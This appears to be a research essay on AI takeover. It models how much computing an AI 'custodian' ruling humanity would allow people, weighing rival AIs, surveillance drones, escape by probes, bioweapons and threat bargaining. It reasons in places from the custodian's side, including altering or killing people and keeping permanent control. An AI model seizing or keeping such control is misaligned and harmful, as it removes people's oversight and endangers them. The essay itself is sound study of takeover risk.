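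Volunteers have also pooled large amounts of computing power for other work. Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI. At that speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes less than five days. This is evidence that people will contribute machines, but only weak evidence that they could train a model with them, because each computer simulating proteins can work alone for a long time.

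### A speed limit without a deadline

The total computing done by a pool is

C = n · s · e · t,

where n is the number of machines, s is the speed of each, e is the fraction of that speed they manage when they work together, and t is time. A custodian can limit n and s, and poor connections reduce e. But if custody has no end date, t can grow without limit, and so can C. A speed limit only determines how long people have to wait.

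Human governments can usually ignore very slow runs. MIRI calculated that 16 H100s, its limit for an unmonitored cluster, would need 730 days to reach its compute ceiling. It noted that such a run would be longer than any before it and that inspectors might detect it before it finished. A treaty may also last only a few decades. But a custodian that intended to rule for ten thousand years would have to consider runs that took a hundred years.

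The machines would wear out before they finished. Llama 3's training was interrupted about once for every six years of chip time, so a single H100 working for 32 years might be interrupted five or six times. Its owner could replace the broken part and continue from the last saved copy of the weights. A phone would have to work for 32,000 years. If each phone lasted ten years, it would do about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 3,200 phones. A custodian that made all the machines could therefore limit the total by limiting how many it ever handed out, but 3,200 is a tiny number when billions of people are replacing their phones.

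People would also have to store the unfinished model and its training text, perhaps ten terabytes, and copy them to new disks before the old ones failed. They would have to want to keep the calculation going, too. Thirty-two years is within one person's career, but a calculation lasting eight hundred years would need about thirty generations to look after it, and only the last would see the result.

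It makes little sense to start such a run while methods are still improving. Suppose the compute needed falls 1.6× a year, about the rate Gundlach found for small training runs. A run started today on one H100 would take 32 years. If its owner waited six years for better methods, the run would take about two, and the project would be over in eight. The project finishes soonest if the owner waits until the run would take 1/ln(r) years, where r is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. For r = 1.6 that is about two years, whatever the starting point. For the phone, it means waiting about 20 years and finishing in the 23rd, if progress lasted that long. Unlimited time would therefore help people under custody mostly by allowing more research. Very long runs would become worthwhile only after research had nearly stopped.

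### When a calculator becomes a computer

The person with a calculator is by far the slowest entry in the table because someone has to choose each operation and press the keys. Making the calculator's chip a million times faster would hardly change the result. A programmable computer stores its instructions, including those for repeating a step or choosing the next one based on the last result, so it can run at full speed without anyone operating it. Given enough time and memory, it can also carry out any calculation that any other computer can.

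A custodian could use this difference by supplying fast devices that do only one job. A machine that could only forecast the weather might safely run at speeds that would be worrying in a laptop. But it is easy to make a device more flexible than its designers intended. The Apollo computer kept most of its software in "rope" memory, which workers wove from wire, so changing a program meant making a new rope. It also had 2,048 rewritable words for data. *Some Funny Things Happened on the Way to the Moon*, an Apollo engineer's memoir, describes how people discovered they could write programs in that memory and run them. By then, NASA required strict approval before anyone did so.

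Graphics chips were repurposed in a similar way, on a much larger scale. Companies developed them to draw video games, and researchers found that the same arithmetic could train neural networks. Any device that multiplies large tables of numbers chosen by its user can do most of the computation for training, whatever it was sold for. A custodian would have to fix which calculations a device can do, as well as its speed, and people could no longer write software for needs the custodian had not foreseen.

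### What people have done with slow computers

The first computer weather forecasts show how much a very slow computer can do. ENIAC, an American machine completed in 1945, weighed 30 tons and could add about 5,000 numbers a second, roughly an eighth of the Apollo computer's speed. It usually broke down every few hours. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) describes how five meteorologists spent 33 days and nights working with it in 1950, punched about 100,000 cards and produced four forecasts. Each forecast looked 24 hours ahead and took about 24 hours to compute.

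Lynch checked the forecasts against modern records of the same days. In three of the four cases, the average error was larger than if the meteorologists had assumed no change. All four forecasts still showed some skill at predicting the differences in pressure that drive winds, and weather services adopted the method within about five years. John von Neumann, who helped start the project, estimated that the ENIAC calculations would have taken five years of work by hand. A few hundred people with calculators could in principle have produced one of the forecasts in a working day, so even if a custodian allowed only calculators, people could still do some weather forecasting, though it would take a lot of labor.

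The Moon landings needed more than the Apollo computer. Each mission carried one in the command module and another in the lunar module, while a slower machine steered the rocket. But engineers in Houston did the main navigation on mainframes. NASA had five IBM System/360 Model 75s there, each running roughly a million instructions a second. A custodian who limited every device to the speed of the Apollo computer would have stopped the program. A limit on total computing would have allowed it, since 3.2 × 10¹³ operations a second, the allowance equal to 32 phones for the whole world, could run about six million such control rooms.

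If computers were limited to the standard of 2000, people would keep nearly everything they did with personal computers then, including email, the web and desktop publishing, and could keep a fair amount of science. In *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, Lynch and Lynch repeated one of the ENIAC forecasts in less than a second on a Nokia phone with an estimated peak speed of 237 million FLOP/s. That is close to the peak of the Cray-1, the first supercomputer at the European center that forecasts weather several days ahead. The Power Mac G4 was about four times as fast as either.

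Work that has grown along with computers, such as detailed climate modeling and the simulation of proteins for new drugs, would lose the most. If all of humanity shared 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and used it only to simulate proteins, it would take 21 hours to do what Folding@home did in one second at its peak.

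## Would a far stronger AI need a ceiling at all?

Limiting the whole world to the speed of 32 phones makes sense only if people with more computing could build something that would harm the custodian. The argument against any fixed ceiling assumes this, since its third premise is that the custodian will not accept a serious risk of a rival. But if the custodian's computers were a trillion times more powerful than everything people had, a rival that would terrify a human government might be only a nuisance to it.

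### Drones and mental arithmetic

In 2022, readers argued about this in the comments on an essay by Ajeya Cotra about AI takeover. One of them thought an AI that had taken over wouldn't need to stop people from building computers. It could have far more compute than anyone could gather on Earth, so it would easily defeat whatever AI people managed to train. It would also have many other ways to deal with humans because their technology would be so far behind, so it wouldn't have to watch for a rival AI in particular.

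Someone replied that the disparity was enormous but didn't settle the matter. An army of a billion soldiers would barely notice an army of a hundred, they wrote, but they were less sure that an AI with a trillion times as much compute would barely notice a small AI, because they had no detailed picture of how minds of such different abilities would fight. Nine days later they added a narrower claim, that the small AI only has to cause the large one notably more trouble than killing all the humans would, even if it doesn't threaten the large one's survival. Killing the humans, they added, might take very little effort.

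Another comment proposed controls that would let people keep advanced technology. The ruling AIs could assign each human several tiny superintelligent police drones to watch and restrain any physical action, and could build controls into every computer and robot. People could then live in great wealth without being able to damage the AIs' civilization. The commenter thought this would take a tiny portion of the solar system's resources.

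The reply was that people would have a very long time to get around the limit. Over 10³⁶ years, a rough guess at how long life could last in the universe, someone as gifted as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan might work out the basics of an AI in their head and share them. People might then find a hidden place to run it, or a material to compute on that the drones weren't tracking.

This is a reasonable worry about permanent custody, but it gives the custodian little reason to lower a compute ceiling. A person who invents AI by thought alone and runs it on something the drones don't recognize as a computer would evade both the police and the ceiling, so even lowering the ceiling enough to ban calculators wouldn't help much.

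### A trillionth of its resources

Paul Christiano took a similar view in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he estimated that security against humans would take less than a trillionth of an advanced civilization's resources. He thought a weak AI might find killing people the easiest way to win a conflict, but a very powerful one would save almost nothing by doing so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that people would gladly spend more than that on many goals, including the good treatment of fictional characters.

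If a custodian captured nearly all of the sun's output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, a trillionth of it would come to roughly 48,000 watts for each of eight billion people. That would power nearly seventy H100 chips per person, and by Carlsmith's estimate one such chip may be fast enough to match a human brain. Even with today's hardware, then, the custodian could run dozens of guards per person. Another commenter beneath the post likewise thought several superintelligent police per human would use little energy compared with what people already use to stay alive. The commenter also thought the AI would give up little by not confining people to a low level of technology.

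Soares did not dispute the estimate and said he hadn't thought much about the question. He expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage without a drawn-out struggle over resources. If anything, that belief supports Christiano, because an AI in that position is least threatened by people with computers.

Soares also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something *like* humans. But he expected it to build an optimized imitation of humanity, which he wouldn't call survival, much as people trying to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. An AI with this sort of concern could alter people to remove the risk that they would build a rival, and then let them have as many computers as they liked.

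Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies the idea of a strong, mostly idle guard to a plan for settling other stars. Every probe would carry a superintelligence, the nightwatchman, that kept a decisive advantage over the colony the probe founded. The colonists would govern themselves, and the plan does not cap their computing, but the nightwatchman would have to be able to audit how they used it and ensure that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only a narrow set of rules. People under a custodian might not have that safeguard.

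### When everyone's methods improve

Better methods help the strong as well as the weak. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of what this does to the distance between them. They write a model's performance as

performance = f_a(f_h(i)).

- i is the money a developer invests in training compute.
- f_h converts that money into a number of operations, and improves as hardware gets cheaper.
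- f_a converts the operations into performance, and improves as algorithms get better.

When either function improves, the price of any fixed level of performance falls, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017, but only $5 by 2021. Any fixed investment, including the leader's, also yields better performance than before, which they call the *performance effect*. As a result, large investors can stay ahead and discover new abilities first, even while their old abilities spread to everyone else.

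The case for an ever-lower ceiling counts only the access effect. To include both, suppose that people have H of computing and the custodian has K, and that their methods multiply the value of that computing by m and M. People's strength as a fraction of the custodian's is then

(m × H) / (M × K).

Suppose the custodian starts with a trillion times as much hardware as people have and methods a million times better, so that people's strength is 10⁻¹⁸ of the custodian's. If people improve their methods a thousandfold and the custodian's stay the same, the fraction rises to 10⁻¹⁵. If people eventually learn everything about building AI, their methods match the custodian's (m = M) and the fraction reaches 10⁻¹². It can go no higher unless people get more hardware. If a rival becomes worrying only at a thousandth of the custodian's strength, people could then have a billion times as much hardware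 before reaching that level.

On this view, a ceiling might exist, but it would never have to fall and could rise as the custodian built more computers for itself.

The real world differs from the model in ways that could help either the custodian or the humans. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone benefits equally from new methods, then note that leading companies keep many of theirs secret. A custodian could do the same while reading all of the humans' research. The model also assumes at first that people can use only AIs they trained themselves, but a stolen copy of an AI's weights would let them skip the investment in training.

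Human governments may end up relying on the same kind of superiority. According to *on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim and the interviewer Rob Wiblin both think that once dangerous models become easy to train, the only lasting protection is for police and governments to have better AI than criminals and terrorists. They find this more terrifying than reassuring because the AIs would confront one another in microseconds and leave humans out of the decisions, though a custodian would not object to leaving humans out.

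### Whether small models catch up

An AI with a trillion times as much compute is less than a trillion times as capable. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the advantage of more compute eventually almost disappears. By "meek" models, they mean models that developers train or run on a small, fixed budget.

They compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One goes on spending $1,000 a year. The other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which gives them 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year (g_h), and from better algorithms, which make each operation worth 2.8 times as much (g_a). If g_i is the yearly growth in the leader's spending, the difference in their pretraining loss after t years is

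ΔL = A · [(g_a · g_h)^t · C₀]^(−α) − A · [(g_a · g_h · g_i)^t · C₀]^(−α).

C₀ is the compute they start with. The paper takes its values from published scaling laws, with A as 1,070, α as 0.155, and an error of 1.7 that no model can remove. Those values give the following gaps.

| Years | Leader's spending relative to the small developer's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 0 |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.20 |
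| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader runs out of errors to correct while the small developer still has plenty. The last row somewhat resembles the contest between a custodian and the humans it rules. It is not a forecast about companies, since the leader would be spending about a hundred trillion dollars a year by year 20.

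People under a ceiling would catch up more slowly, since better chips wouldn't let them exceed it. If their methods improved 1.6× a year, about the rate Gundlach found for small training runs, their distance from a perfect predictor of text would halve every nine or ten years, compared with every four years if their methods improved 3× a year.

The evidence that this is already happening is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models with those that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens to run, and found that the cheaper models had caught up remarkably. When they compared models by size instead, the gap looked constant or growing. Size is only a rough guide to training compute, so they call the data inconclusive.

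What they measured also has a built-in limit, because a model that predicts human text perfectly can't get any better at that task, but an AI that has taken over the world presumably does things that no human text describes. They say they are unsure whether the argument holds for AIs that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data. They also make an exception for competition, where a tiny difference in ability can decide who wins, as in a running race.

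### Passing a test and winning a fight

Members of the same group returned to the problem a year later. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask which measures of ability bring small and large models together. They call a measure P meek if

P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0 as t grows,

for any growth rates b > a > 1. In other words, one developer's compute can grow exponentially faster than another's forever, and their scores still converge. They prove that this happens with every measure that has a maximum, provided that more compute never lowers the score. If a measure has no maximum, the scores converge only when it rises more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. They call the remaining measures "mighty".

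Two models can have nearly the same accuracy per step but differ greatly in how long a job they can finish. Suppose a small model makes one mistake in every thousand steps and a large one makes one in ten thousand, so their accuracies are 99.9% and 99.99%. If a single mistake ruins a job, the longest job a model can finish with probability q is about −ln(q)/ε steps, where ε is its error rate. With a 50% chance of success, the small model can manage about 700 steps and the large one about 7,000.

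Chess shows the difference between reaching a standard and beating an opponent. Any cheap phone can now defeat the world champion, so for someone who only wants to beat humans, a bigger computer adds nothing. It still helps against another computer. In a common model of games, player i beats player j with probability

γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j),

where γ is a player's strength. Researchers have found that in several board games strength grows as a power of training compute. If it grew as the square root, an AI with a trillionth of its opponent's compute would have a millionth of the strength and win about one game in a million.

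War differs from chess, and a custodian that survived one attack would probably make the next one harder. But the chess example suggests which abilities a custodian should worry about. Better methods bring people steadily closer to any fixed standard, such as being able to design a dangerous virus, but not necessarily closer to defeating an opponent that has the same methods and vastly more hardware. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar distinction about export controls on AI chips. They write that such controls "function as a delay rather than a permanent ceiling" where an ability has a useful maximum, but can keep a rival behind for good where more ability always helps.

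### Attacks that superior strength doesn't stop

The custodian's advantage helps less where attacking is much easier than defending. Pilz and colleagues give the example of toxic agents. An AI that is excellent at predicting how proteins behave may still fail to find a cure for an agent that a weaker AI helped design. Such tools can also take little compute to train. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly three thousand times less than GPT-3. Three or four of the trillion-FLOP/s laptops could do that much computing in a year.

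A biological virus would hurt people but not the custodian's machines. An AI indifferent to humans could ignore it, but a custodian that wants them alive could not. Its concern for people therefore gives it a reason both to let them have computers and to fear what they might do to one another with them.

Some physicists have speculated about a far worse case, false vacuum decay, in which a disturbance would change the state of space itself and destroy everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Forethought hopes that physics doesn't allow it, but says that if anyone could trigger it, enforcement would have to be almost perfect, since nobody could respond afterwards. A little cheating would be tolerable, by contrast, in collecting taxes from colonies. If such a weapon existed and a modest AI could work out how to build it, the custodian's trillionfold advantage would offer little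 protection. However, a custodian that had studied the physics might find it easier to guard whatever equipment the weapon needed than to guard every computer.

Even a rival that was far weaker than the custodian on Earth could also escape by launching a small, fast probe and settling another star first. It could then build its own industry there. Distance would protect it, because news of a seized galaxy could take millions of years to reach neighboring galaxies. That is why Forethought's nightwatchman stops every departing probe that doesn't carry a copy of it. To guard against escape, a custodian could watch launch sites, which are presumably harder to hide than laptops.

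Or the rival might bargain by threatening to destroy everything the custodian owned. If the threat had a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the custodian would lose a millionth of its holdings on average by refusing to deal. It might prefer to hand over something smaller, such as a few asteroids. That could still be thousands of times more than the trillionth of its holdings that Christiano thought it would need for security. The custodian might refuse all such deals so that nobody gained by making threats, but a rival might then occasionally carry one out.

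These concerns are more pressing if other AIs are as powerful as the custodian. Christiano thought humanity would most likely die after a takeover because of a conflict among powerful AIs, in which one could gain a much larger share of everything by being a few days faster. In a close contest, even a weak human-built AI might be useful to the custodian's rivals.

A new custodian would be vulnerable for a simpler reason. It would not yet own the sun and would have to start with the computers people had built. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about one H100 for every 500 people, compared with seventy chips per person in the earlier calculation. The custodian would depend on power stations and chip factories that people knew how to sabotage, and a rival trained in an overlooked data center might be nearly as strong. At this stage, a strict ceiling makes sense even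 if danger depends only on a rival's strength relative to the custodian's. The custodian could then relax the limit as it grew stronger, even though falling compute requirements seem to call for tightening it.

### Putting a price on the risk

Whether the custodian should allow computing at all comes down to comparing a few quantities, each as a fraction of the resources the custodian has in a year:

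- p is the chance per year that people build a rival that does damage.
- D is the damage it does.
- G is the yearly cost of guarding against it.
- V is the yearly value the custodian places on people having computers.

It gains by allowing computers if

V > G + p × D.

Strictly, G and p should include only the extra cost and risk of letting people have computers, compared with a ban. Police would have to enforce a ban too, and people might still find a way around it. If drones already watched everyone, letting people have computers might add very little to the cost or the risk.

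Christiano's figures of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ can serve as values for G and p. He gave them as upper limits and didn't say what period the chance covered, so treating it as yearly is an assumption.

| Damage from a rival | Expected loss per year (p × D) | V must be more than about |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of a year's resources | 10⁻¹² | 2 trillionths |
| A year's resources | 10⁻⁹ | a billionth |
| A thousand years' resources | 10⁻⁶ | a millionth |

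In the first row, guarding against a rival uses as many resources as the AI expects to lose to one. In the other rows, the resources used for guarding hardly matter, and nearly everything depends on how much harm a successful rival could do. An AI that cared nothing about people would have a V of zero, so it would ban computers in every row, and would probably go further and kill the people if that took fewer resources. An AI that valued human computing at even a hundred-thousandth of its resources would allow it in every row.

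The length of the custodian's rule makes no difference if D is fixed, because every extra year adds the same benefit and the same expected loss. It matters a great deal if a rival could take everything. The loss then includes all the remaining years, which average T/2 over a reign of T years. As long as the total risk is small, the condition becomes

V > G + p × T / 2.

The next table gives the highest yearly risk that would satisfy it, ignoring the small cost of guarding.

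| Length of custody | If V is a billionth | If V is a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 years | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 billion years, about the sun's remaining life | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

In each column, the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years gives the same total, either two in a billion or two in a thousand. A custodian with everything to lose can accept a fixed amount of risk over its whole reign, so the longer it reigns, the less risk it can accept each year. An impatient AI would be more permissive. If it cared 1% less about each later year, the whole future would be worth only about a hundred years of resources to it, and with V at a billionth it could tolerate a yearly risk of about 10⁻¹¹ forever.

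Christiano's argument that tiny preferences decide the outcome applies here, but V measures the value of people's *computing*, not of their lives. A custodian might care enough to keep humans fed and healthy but see little point in their having laptops, particularly if it ran the hospitals and forecast the weather itself. The value would also level off, because the first computers would bring people most of the benefit. A thousandth data center would bring very little while adding to the risk. So even a tolerant custodian would probably set a ceiling, though perhaps a high one, at the point where more computing was no longer worth the risk.

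The formulas hold p constant, but it would probably change. If the custodian's growing strength halved the yearly risk every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 15 times the risk in the first year, so an endless reign would be little more dangerous than a short one. If better methods doubled the yearly risk every ten years instead, a risk of one in a trillion would grow to one in a billion within a century and keep rising. We would expect the first pattern if a rival had to overpower the custodian, but the second is more likely if the rival only had to discover one weapon that strength can't defend against.
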